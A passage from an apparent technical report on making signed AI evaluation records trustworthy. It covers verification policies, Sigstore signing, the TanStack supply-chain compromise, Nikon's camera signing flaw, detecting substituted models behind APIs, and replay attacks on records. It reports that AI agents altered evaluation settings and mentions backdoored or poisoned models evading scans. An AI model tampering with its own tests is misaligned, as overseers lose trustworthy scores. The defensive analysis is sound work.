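JWT developers have had to distinguish types of token retroactively. OpenID Connect's logout tokens must not contain a field that login tokens use, so that software expecting a login token will reject them. Sheffer and colleagues recommend giving every new kind of token an explicit type and writing validation rules so that no token can pass as two kinds. Requiring a type in an existing format would make new software reject old tokens. Software could instead check the type only when one is present, which avoids this problem but still lets untyped tokens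 through. In-toto statements have always required a predicate type, so an evaluation format built on them can require the expected type from the start.

### What belongs in the verification policy

The remedy in all these cases is for the algorithm, key, scope, audience and claim type to come from the reader's verification policy, never from the document. The document may still contain them, but the verifier should use them only to compare with the policy or to select from options that the policy already allows. A policy for Alder Lab's test results might look like this:

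| Setting | What the policy specifies | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | ECDSA with SHA-256, with a signature always required | Unsigned records and key confusion |
| Key | The lab's key for published results, obtained from the lab beforehand | Records signed with a key that an attacker supplied |
| Scope | This key may sign test results, but not build records or model releases | A key for one purpose working for another, as with Storm-0558 |
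| Audience | Any reader for public scores; this company and this use for approvals | An approval for one system working in another |
| Claim type | The predicate type for test results | A build record passing as an evaluation, as with Cosign |

Software should refuse to run if any of these settings is missing. Several of the flaws in Authlib and Cosign arose because the software carried on without a key or a type check and reported success.

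Such a policy must be updated when algorithms become obsolete or signers change keys, as IBM did between versions of Granite. A developer could help by publishing a recommended policy, but readers should not download it from the same place as the model, because anyone able to replace the model there could also replace the policy. Even an up-to-date policy will accept a false record if an intruder takes over the signer's release pipeline and signs it with the right key.

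## Genuine signatures from hijacked or deceived signers

Storm-0558 could forge Microsoft logins in 2023 because a signing key from 2016 still worked. Sigstore's short-lived keys largely remove that risk. But an attacker can still get a false claim signed by taking over the account or automated system that requests the keys, or by feeding false data to a signer that works as designed.

### How Sigstore issues a certificate

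Sigstore's *Threat Model* and Sigstore's *Security model* describe the process. If an employee of Alder Lab signs the HarborQA record, these steps follow:

1. The signing program creates a key pair in memory.
2. The employee logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token naming the employee's account.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority.
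4. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that links the public key to the account, and enters the certificate in a public log.
5. The program signs the record with the private key.
6. The program sends the signature and certificate to a second public log, Rekor, which returns a signed timestamp. The program then discards the private key.

The verifier checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected account, and that the timestamp falls within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime.

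A Sigstore private key is never written to disk or sent to Sigstore's services. When someone steals a long-lived key, the owner has to notice, ask the authority to revoke the certificate, and hope that news of the revocation reaches every verifier. A thief who copied a Sigstore key could use it for a few minutes at most. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) says this drastically reduces both the threat of key theft and the damage it can do.

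Automated systems can sign in the same way. GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases software, runs a list of steps called a *workflow*. When a workflow needs a certificate, GitHub issues a token that names the project's repository and the workflow, and Fulcio copies those details into the certificate. Sigstore recommends that AI training workflows also request certificates this way, each lasting just long enough to sign one model.

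The approach spread quickly. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million Sigstore signatures in the 13 months after the tool's public release in 2021, and lists npm, PyPI and the Java registry Maven among its adopters.

### What a stolen login can sign

According to Sigstore, a valid signature guarantees that the signer logged in with the named identity at the stated time, but not that they had any right to the account or should have signed the file. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* calls a signature "a proof of access to that identity".

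Sigstore lists what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can sign | Defence or recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Anything that readers accept from that account | Two-factor login; recovery through the identity provider |
| An identity provider | Anything that readers accept from any of its accounts | Account owners can spot unexpected certificates in the public log |
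| Fulcio | Anything, in anyone's name | Sigstore can use its root keys to withdraw trust in Fulcio |
| The root keys | Anything, by impersonating Sigstore's own services | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore cannot recover without the root keys |

Five people from different companies and universities hold Sigstore's root keys, and any change to the main keys needs signatures from three of them. An ordinary account is much less protected. Sigstore recommends two-factor login, but the login standard doesn't let it check whether an account uses it, so a reader can't tell either. The public logs help only if someone watches them, and even then that person can find a false signature only after the attacker has made it.

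PyPI suggests that users' software remember which identity signed a project's first release and warn them if a later release is signed by a different one. This would catch an impostor with a similar name, but not an attacker who signs from inside the project's usual workflow.

### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, an attacker did this to TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries for building websites. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) records that 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each package, appeared on npm within about six minutes. At least one of the packages had more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

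The malicious code stole passwords and access keys from any computer that installed it. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. SLSA counts more than 170 packages in the wider outbreak, including some from Mistral AI. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but did not reach its customers' production systems.

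The attacker stole no npm password and did not change TanStack's release workflow. The attack combined three weaknesses:

- A workflow that examined proposed changes ran outsiders' code with the project's own permissions.
- That workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the release workflow, so an outsider's files could pass from one to the other.
- Code running inside the release workflow could read the token that proved the workflow's identity.

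The attacker used that token to obtain certificates from Fulcio and sign provenance for the malicious packages. The provenance correctly identified the build service, repository and workflow, because the packages did come from that workflow. Short-lived keys did not help, since the attacker's code was running when the workflow could request one. PyPI's alarm for a change of identity would not have gone off either.

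### SLSA's build levels

Several reports said the malicious packages had valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, the highest level. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company StepSecurity made this claim. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

SLSA defines the levels as follows:

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
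|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, with or without a signature | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code; anyone can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | A hosted service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secret away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

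The level describes the build platform. Someone has to examine the platform and decide how far to trust its signatures, and readers can then apply that decision to every package it builds. A valid signature shows which platform made the record but not what level the platform has reached, so readers need to get the level from another source.

At SLSA Level 2, an attacker who registers a package with a misleading name cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository. But according to SLSA, readers at this level trust every developer who can influence the build.

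Level 3 prohibits the failures that the attacker exploited. One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, or affect the environment of a later build. No build may have access to the platform's signing secrets. SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route. That seems right, because the malicious code had no other way into the release workflow. Level 3 would not have fixed the workflow that ran outsiders' code. SLSA considers this fault outside its scope and warns that it exposes projects to other attacks, such as the theft of publishing passwords.

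Moving to Level 3 also requires users to trust another party. On GitHub, developers currently reach that level by using a shared release workflow instead of writing their own, so their users have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

### What accurate provenance leaves out

SLSA concedes that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no rule about the resulting attestation can undo the damage. The attestation records the builder, source and settings, but it cannot show that the code that ran was what the developer intended. A policy that required TanStack's usual builder, repository and workflow would have accepted all 84 malicious versions.

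SLSA's newer Source Track records how each change entered a project, such as whether a second person reviewed it. This helps against an attacker who slips bad code past a careless reviewer. It would probably have done little to protect TanStack's users, because the malicious code came in through the cache and nobody had to approve it.

Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, which was a warning sign outside the attestations. The workflow's tests caught a problem, but only after the attacker had used the token to publish. Standard verification tools check the signature and the contents of the provenance, but not whether the run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A more careful attacker could have made the runs finish normally, so such an alert is useful only as an extra layer.

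### The Nikon camera that signed an AI image

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera, which then signed a record of where each picture came from.

Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would also sign pictures it had not taken. The flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which combines several images into one. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the camera accepted an image from a different camera as one of the exposures and signed the result as its own. Horshack later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

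The camera did not check where the image had come from before signing it, so Horshack could obtain false signatures without stealing the key or breaking the cryptography. Even perfect protection of the key would not have prevented this.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud. Later that month, Nikon told users it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch.

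This also affected honest photographers, whose pictures lost their proof of origin. When a thief steals a key on a known date, the owner can sometimes revoke it from that date and keep earlier signatures valid. Sigstore's system for distributing its own service keys allows this. Nikon had no safe earlier period because the flaw had existed since the function's release, and nobody could tell the signature on a genuine photograph from the signature on a forged one.

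The revocation had little immediate effect on people checking pictures. The available C2PA checking tools could look up whether a certificate was still valid but did not do so by default, so Horshack's forged pictures continued to pass unless the user turned the check on. Nikon could not change that default, so Horshack asked the maintainers of one tool, c2patool, to make the check automatic.

Nikon's service was still disabled almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists no repair to the signing function among the changes in the camera's October update.

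### Keeping the signing key away from the model under test

Evaluators like Alder Lab could run into both problems. Every evaluation brings in material from the party under test. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) points out that model files can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads them. Tests of AI agents also let the agent run commands. If the workflow that runs the test can also request a certificate, outside code could sign under the lab's name, which is the same weakness TanStack had.

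The model itself may also interfere. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, AI agents altered evaluation settings on the company's own systems.

The lab could apply SLSA's Level 3 requirements by dividing the work between two machines:

- **The test machine** loads the model, asks it the questions and saves its answers. It has no signing key, cannot request a certificate, and does not hold the answer key. The lab sets it up afresh for each test and shares no cache between tests.
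- **The grading machine** never loads the model. It reads the saved answers as plain data, grades them, calculates the score and signs the record.

A coding benchmark needs a third machine because grading involves running programs the model wrote. That machine should not have access to the signing key either.

*Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) proposes a separate signing service for software containers. With Cosign, the build system usually creates the signing keys itself. A separate service gives attackers fewer ways in, and its operator can isolate it or run it on protected hardware, such as a trusted execution environment.

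Nikon's experience shows that moving the key is not enough, because a signing service that accepts any number sent to it will sign false scores as well as true ones. SLSA's rules have a similar gap, since even Level 3 allows build steps to supply the digest of their own output. The platform then attests to how the build ran, but the result comes from the build itself. In an evaluation, that result is the score, which readers care about most.

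The grading machine should therefore calculate the score from the saved answers instead of accepting one from the test machine. Before signing, it should also check that the run finished without errors, that every question has an answer, and that the settings match those in the record. Checking that the run succeeded would have held up the TanStack releases if a separate service had controlled publication.

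These precautions protect an honest evaluator from outsiders and from the model, but they do not stop a developer that tests its own model from signing any score it likes. Hugging Face's "verified" badge relies less on the developer, because the evaluation runs on Hugging Face's computers. How much that helps depends on whether code in the developer's run can reach the secret used to create the token.

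### Requiring several signers

With ordinary Sigstore signing, one hijacked login is enough to produce a valid signature. *DiVerify* (2024) describes an extension that checks the signer's identity in several ways and requires a minimum number of checks to succeed. An attacker who controls only one identity provider would then be unable to sign. A prototype built on Sigstore added little delay.

An evaluator could also require signatures from several people or organisations. Suppose there are n signers, an attacker has probability p of taking over each one, and success with one does not make the others easier. If readers require t valid signatures, the attacker's chance of getting enough of them is:

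P = Σₖ₌ₜⁿ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k signers out of n. If p is 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding against a single signer. When readers require two signatures out of three, the chance falls to 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03%.

The calculation is too optimistic if the signers share a weakness. For example, if three employees log in through the same provider, one attack on that provider could compromise all of them. The signers also need to check the claim for themselves. If three people sign a score because it appeared on the grading machine's screen, an attacker only has to compromise that machine.

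Requiring more signatures can also stop honest users from publishing. If one of three signers loses access to an account, the other two can still publish under a two-out-of-three rule, but not under a rule that requires all three.

### Running the test again

The best check on a possibly hijacked signer is for someone else to repeat the work. In software, *rebuilders* build the package from the same source code on their own computers. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give identical files, any difference from the published package is a sign of tampering. In TanStack's case, a rebuilder would not have shared the poisoned cache, so its packages would not have matched the malicious ones.

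SLSA warns that rebuilders must be independent. If they all use the same build software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can compromise all of them. Rebuilding also fails to catch malicious code already in the source, since every rebuilder will build the same malicious program. Similarly, if a benchmark's questions leaked into a model's training data, two independent labs will get the same inflated score.

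Scores are harder to compare than software packages, because many models choose their words partly at random and give different answers each time. Suppose HarborQA has 1,000 questions, the model's long-run average is 83.4%, and chance affects each question separately. The score from one run then has a standard deviation of at most:

√(0.834 × 0.166 / 1000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two runs is at most √2 times that of a single run, or about 1.7 points. Two honest labs would therefore differ by more than about 3.3 points at most one time in 20. A repeat test would easily expose a lab that signed 83.4% for a model that scores 38.4%, but it could not expose someone who added a single point.

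Publishing the model's answers would allow a more exact check. Anyone with the answer key could regrade them by the same rules and should get exactly the same score. Regrading would reveal an error or false figure in the grading, but not changes made to the answers before the lab saved them.

Repeat tests also require access to the software or model. SLSA notes that owners of closed-source software would have to either show their code to several outside rebuilders, which many would refuse to do, or pay for several independent systems of their own. Developers who keep their models private face a similar choice. Outsiders can often test a private model through its online service, but they cannot hash its files.

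Tan and colleagues propose a checkpoint that every model must pass before it enters a company's systems. The checkpoint verifies signed claims about the model's training, release and evaluation, scans its files for dangerous code, and then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. It quarantines any model with missing evidence until someone can investigate. Tan and colleagues have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet.

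A signed record from a hijacked workflow would pass the signature check, so the checkpoint would have to rely on its scans. These might have caught the TanStack malware, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning cannot reliably find a subtle *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. For high-risk uses, a company could also require matching results from two evaluators that do not share a login provider, a workflow or testing software. The comparison is meaningful only if both tested the same model on the same version of the benchmark.

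## Binding an evaluation result to the right model and the right test

Two labs can check each other's scores only if they tested the same model in the same way. A signed record therefore has to identify the model and the test precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether they have the same ones. Alder Lab's record includes a digest of the model's files, but it describes the test only in words and leaves out much of the software around the model.

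### Names and digests

A model's name is a weak subject for a signed claim because nothing ties it to one set of files. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards* that different sources may list a single model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". They had to build a list of aliases before they could compare scores across sources.

One name can also refer to several models. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports of attackers who uploaded models to Hugging Face under names that resembled a reputable organisation's or a famous model's. They also cite the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, in which Huynh and Hardouin uploaded a model designed to give false information on chosen topics. A model altered this way could do well on any benchmark that avoids those topics, so a good score would not rule out tampering.

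The altered model and the original would have had different digests because their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) differed, but the digests alone would not have shown which model had been altered.

Digests can also be too strict. Sigstore's signing tool so far hashes only a model's files, though its design allows for hashing the weights inside them. If someone saves the same weights in another file format, the digest changes and a genuine score no longer matches. An evaluator can avoid this by listing a digest for each format it has checked.

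### What a digest of the weights leaves out

The weights need other parts around them to answer a question, and changing any of these can change a score.

| Part | What it does | Where it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens, the words and parts of words that the model processes | The model's folder |
| Chat template | Marks which text comes from the user, the model and the operator | The model's folder |
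| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour | Often a separate download |
| Quantization | Stores the weights less precisely to save memory | A separate set of files, or a setting in the software that loads the model |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's request | The operator's software |
| Safety filter | Blocks some requests and answers | Separate software or a second model |
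| Tools | Let the model search the web or run code, for example | The operator's software |

A digest of the weights file covers none of these parts. A digest of the whole folder, as in an OMS signature, normally also covers the tokenizer and chat template. The rest depends on how someone runs the model. For example, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) recommends adding Llama Guard, a separate model that checks requests and answers for harmful content. If an evaluator tested a Llama model with this filter on, the safety score would not apply to the same weights without it.

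The effect of quantization varies by model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with quantized copies, which stored each number in 8 bits. Llama 3 8B scored 20.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and its quantized copy scored 15.2%. The larger Llama 3 70B scored 35.6% in both versions. A reader who plans to run a quantized copy can't assume the published score still holds.

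The software that runs a model can also affect its results. When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, users found that its quality varied between services. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the services' early implementations, which he expected to need several days of adjustment. If that explanation is right, the same weights gave noticeably different results. Cai and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they sent 100 prompts to outside services running two open models. Even with settings that always pick the likeliest next token, the outputs never exactly matched those from their own computers.

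### Paths that the verifier ignores

Even when a signature covers a whole folder, the verifier doesn't check files that the user tells it to skip. IBM's published command for checking older Granite models skips `.git` and `.gitattributes`. Both belong to Git, a program many people use to download models. The `.git` folder contains Git's own records, which can differ between users' copies, and `.gitattributes` tells Git how to handle certain files. Sigstore's tool skips Git-related paths by default.

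The exceptions are useful because the tool compares the complete list of files with the signed list. IBM warns users to make sure nobody has added, removed or changed a file before they run the check. Without an exception for Git's records, an unaltered copy downloaded through Git would fail, and users might think the check was broken.

The verifier does not hash files in ignored paths, so the check passes whatever they contain. This does little harm as long as the program that loads the model never reads those files. But suppose an engineer edits Larkspur-8B's chat template, sees the check fail and tells the verifier to ignore that file just to get rid of the error. The check will now pass for any chat template, including one that adds hidden instructions to every request.

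The reader's verification policy should therefore list the exceptions as a few exact paths, and the loading program should use only files that the verifier hashed. The evaluator should also publish its own exceptions, because otherwise readers can't tell which files in the evaluator's folder the digest doesn't cover.

### Models behind an API

Many models are available only through an *API*, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The reader can't hash such a model's weights, and a digest of the weights signed by the provider doesn't show which model produced the answers.

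Providers have a reason to cheat, since a smaller or quantized model costs less to run. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026). They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested 24 endpoints from three popular services, each offering a named model, with a fingerprinting method that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the test, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

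On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three services. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that unstable service can also cause poor results. Their tests cover only three of the 17 services. Still, an honest researcher who used one of these APIs could easily sign an accurately measured score under the wrong model's name.

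Cai and colleagues tested several ways for users to detect a substitution:

| Method | How it works | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A program learns to tell two models' writing apart | About 49–52% accuracy between a model and its quantized copy, no better than guessing |
| Asking the model | The user asks it who it is | It knew its family name at best, and a system prompt could often make it give another |
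| Model equality testing | A statistical test compares many responses from the API and a genuine copy | It failed when the provider used a quantized copy for only 20% of requests |
| Benchmarks | The user compares the API's score with the published one | Quantized copies usually scored about the same |
| Log probabilities | The user compares the probabilities that the API and a genuine copy give to each token | The strongest signal, but affected by hardware and software |

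Earlier research had reached about 98% accuracy with text classifiers when the two models were unrelated, so the method works for crude substitutions. Model equality testing looks for subtler differences. It measures the distance between the API's responses, P, and those from a genuine copy, Q:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are responses from P, y and y′ are responses from Q, and k counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. The distance is large if responses within each group resemble one another more than they resemble responses in the other group. To check whether the distance is larger than chance would explain, the test shuffles the responses between the groups many times and recalculates the distance each time.

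A provider can defeat any test that uses familiar questions by recognising them and sending only those requests to the genuine model. It can also withhold log probabilities, as four of the 11 providers in the study already did in March 2025. The comparison also needs a copy of the genuine weights, so it does not work for a model whose weights only its developer has.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), published two months later, describes a test based on ranks. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model many times on one prompt, scores the responses and finds where the API's response ranks among them. With 100 responses from the copy, there are 101 possible ranks, and all should be equally likely if the API runs the same model. An uneven distribution of ranks over many prompts suggests a substitution. The paper reports trials on quantized, fine-tuned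 and fully replaced models, and on three public APIs.

Honest providers complicate all these tests because they choose different settings. Some add a system prompt, discourage repeated words or change the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, treats all such settings as legitimate and looks for individual responses that none of them would explain.

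The method scores every token of a response with a genuine copy of the model. Let sₜ be how surprising the token at position t is to that copy, Hₜ the average surprise to expect there, and σₜ² the variance. The response's score is:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Legitimate settings shift all the scores together, so the auditor picks the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. The auditor treats responses that still score above 3 as suspicious, and flags the provider if the number of suspicious responses exceeds a limit based on running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

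*API-TAIL* reports tests on 26 honest endpoints for two open models, where no endpoint triggered false alarms in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. When a cheating provider sent about 10% of an audit's 200 requests to another model, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Model equality testing and the rank test, adapted to allow for the same range of settings, caught none of the substitutions in the same comparison. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

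The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, from its developer's own platform. Under ordinary user settings, it never detected the substitution at a 10% substitution rate, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. Presumably the older release's output is too similar to the new one's.

A pass from API-TAIL also doesn't establish which configuration a provider is running, because the method deliberately tolerates differences in precision and system prompts. That tolerance is fair to providers, but a reader needs those details to know whether Alder Lab's score applies to a particular service. Proving which model ran requires special hardware or cryptography on the provider's side.

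### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

Substitution can also happen openly, when a developer tests one version of a model and releases another. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced that "an experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The rating put Llama 4 in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

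Testers then noticed that the leaderboard version was not the one people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had correctly labelled the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" but did not say that the result did not apply to the public model. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by The Technology Express, called it "a chat-optimized version we experimented with" and said Meta routinely experimented with custom variants.

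LMArena replied that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The site also promised to tighten its policies, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version, according to the statement reproduced in Willison (2025). The Decoder describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. By 12 April, the public version ranked 32nd.

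In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Al-Dahle had earlier denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions.

Meta's announcement was literally accurate about which version had the rating, so this is partly a case of misreading. If the leaderboard entry had included a digest, software could have compared it with the public files and reported a mismatch. But LMArena could not have calculated the digest itself if it reached the model only through an API. It would have needed a digest from Meta and an assurance that the model answering was the one the digest identified.

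### Is the evaluated system the released one?

Before releasing a model, a developer may publish a *safety case*, an argument that the model is safe enough, and invite outside auditors to test it. The developer then publishes the results. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital affairs minister, argues that for nearly every major release, outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one they are using or that the published transcript is complete. This remains true even if the testing tools are open source. The model sold under a given version number might also change from one day to the next.

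Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers commonly provide a hash for each component, and proposes three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash in the ID of each deployed version and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which makes a test repeatable.
2. The developer records the safety tests on protected hardware, with complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
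3. The developer deposits an exact copy of the deployed system with a third party, for release on a schedule set in advance. People can then check the hash and the transcript.

The first step achieves little alone, because a hash in a model's ID is still the provider's claim and outsiders need the weights to repeat the test. Until the release in step three, the hash only commits the developer to one model, since a different model would not match it. Checking the released weights could expose a false claim, but perhaps years after people relied on it.

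The hash must also cover more than the weights. Tang's example is the "For You" recommendation engine, which SpaceXAI asked Tang to help release. Publishing only the weights could have helped fraudsters and would not have identified which system the company had released.

### Fixing the test

A benchmark's name is as ambiguous as a model's. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH". The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that score as the accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family. Comparing it with a score on another part of MATH would mean comparing results from two different tests.

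Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had given 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. When several organisations reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

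A record should therefore fix the following parts of the test:

**The benchmark's version.** Hugging Face keeps each benchmark's questions and configuration file in the same repository, so the optional revision hash in its evaluation files identifies the version of both. A version number alone is reliable only if nobody changes the files it refers to.

**The prompts and sampling settings** include the exact wording around each question, any worked examples, the temperature and the maximum answer length. Cai and colleagues note that if a provider hides the temperature, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from a high temperature or a different model.

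A **scaffold** is the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes or correct its own work during a test. A score obtained with a scaffold measures the model and scaffold together, so the record needs the digests of both.

The record has to specify how many attempts the model had at each question and whether the score counts the best attempt, the average or the most common answer. If a model solves a question with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves 60% of questions with one try each would solve 93.6% at least once in three tries, if all the questions were equally hard for it.

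The **grader** is the program, person or model that marks the answers. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder, Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. Because the change helped one model far more than the other, it could also have altered a ranking.

The **raw logs** contain every prompt, answer and score. If the signed record includes a digest of the logs, the lab can't replace them without detection before someone regrades the test. The digest doesn't show whether the lab ran other tests and left them out.

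### The completed record

Alder Lab can now fill in both sides of its record. The details are again invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Model** | |
| Model files | SHA-256, 9f2c…41ab, covering the weights, tokenizer and chat template |
| Ignored paths | `.git` and `.gitattributes` |
| Adapter | None |
| Precision | 16-bit, as released |
| System prompt | None |
| Safety filter | None |
| Software that ran the model | Name, version and digest |
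| **Test** | |
| Benchmark | HarborQA 2.1, with a digest of the dataset |
| Questions | All 1,000 |
| Prompt | Digest of the template and its five worked examples |
| Sampling | Temperature 0, at most 2,000 tokens per answer |
| Scaffold and tools | None |
| Attempts | One per question, with no retries |
| Grader | Digest of the marking program, including the answer formats it accepts |
| Raw logs | Digest of the complete logs |
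| **Result** | 834 of 1,000 correct, or 83.4% |
| **Evaluator and date** | Alder Lab, 12 March 2026 |

Entries such as "none" are worth including because a missing field could mean either that the lab used no system prompt or that it forgot to mention one.

Separate entries for each part of the model configuration let the reader decide which differences matter. A single digest of the whole configuration would rarely match anyone else's, because most companies write their own system prompt and changing one word of it would make the record appear to describe a different system. A company that adds a safety filter might still accept the 83.4% as evidence of what the model knows, but not a safety score measured before the filter was added. Its verification policy should list the fields that have to match, and verification should stop if one is missing.

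For a model behind an API, the lab should leave out any digest it can't calculate. It can record the provider, the exact model ID, the address it used, the settings it requested, the start and end times, and a digest of the saved answers. If the provider supplies a signed digest of its model, the lab can include that as the provider's claim.

### What confidentiality prevents

Some of these fields refer to things the lab or the developer wants to keep secret. Benchmark owners hide questions so that developers can't train on them, and the raw logs would reveal those questions. Developers may also keep their weights, system prompts and safety filters private.

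A digest of a secret file lets its owner prove later that the file has not changed, but it doesn't let a reader inspect the file or repeat the test. For a short secret, such as a one-line system prompt, the owner should add a random value before hashing, as in selective disclosure, so that nobody can confirm a guess.

An evaluator can show the hidden material to a trusted auditor, but the public must then take the auditor's word. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical alternative tried by Google DeepMind, which used cryptographically secure environments to make benchmarks of proprietary models more trustworthy.

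## Outdated, withdrawn and selectively published claims

A complete and accurate record can still mislead someone who reads it after it is outdated, or without the other records needed to interpret it. Suppose Alder Lab discovers in June that its grading program accepted some wrong answers, and signs a corrected score of 76.2%. The March record, which reports 83.4%, still has a valid signature and a digest that matches the model, so a distributor who prefers the higher score can keep handing it out.

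### Four attacks on software updates

Software distributors dealt with this problem first. A *package manager* is a program that downloads and installs software, often from mirror sites run by outside organisations. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) examined ten package managers and found that a malicious mirror could attack all of them, including the seven that supported signatures.

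The researchers invented a company and an administrator, rented a server for $200 a month and applied to five Linux distributions to run an official mirror. All five accepted, and military and government computers were among those that connected to the server.

The mirror had no signing key, but it could serve old files that the distribution had signed. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* explains that the user's computer could verify the signature on a list of packages but could not detect that the list was out of date. The user might then install a package version with a known security hole.

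There are four variants. Applied to Alder Lab's records, they work like this:

| Attack | What the distributor does | What the reader wrongly believes | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Gives a new reader the March record in July | 83.4% is the current score | An expiry date |
| Rollback | Gives the March record to a reader who has already seen the correction | The lab has gone back to 83.4% | A version number |
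| Freeze | Keeps serving the lab's list of records from March | Nothing has changed since March | An expiry date |
| Mix-and-match | Shows the corrected accuracy score beside a safety score that the lab withdrew on the same day | Both scores are current | A snapshot, which is one signed list of all the current records |

The reader's software stops a rollback by storing the highest version number it has received and rejecting anything lower. This does not help a new reader, who has no earlier version number to compare. An expiry date protects both new and returning readers, provided the computer's clock is right. If the lab signs a list that lasts seven days, a distributor can hide a correction for at most seven days.

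The software also has to use these fields. Three of the package managers in the 2008 study received a signed timestamp but never checked whether a new list was older than the last one. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a later case in go-tuf, a program for secure updates. The program compared each new version number with zero instead of the last trusted version, so the check always passed. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw.

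### The Update Framework

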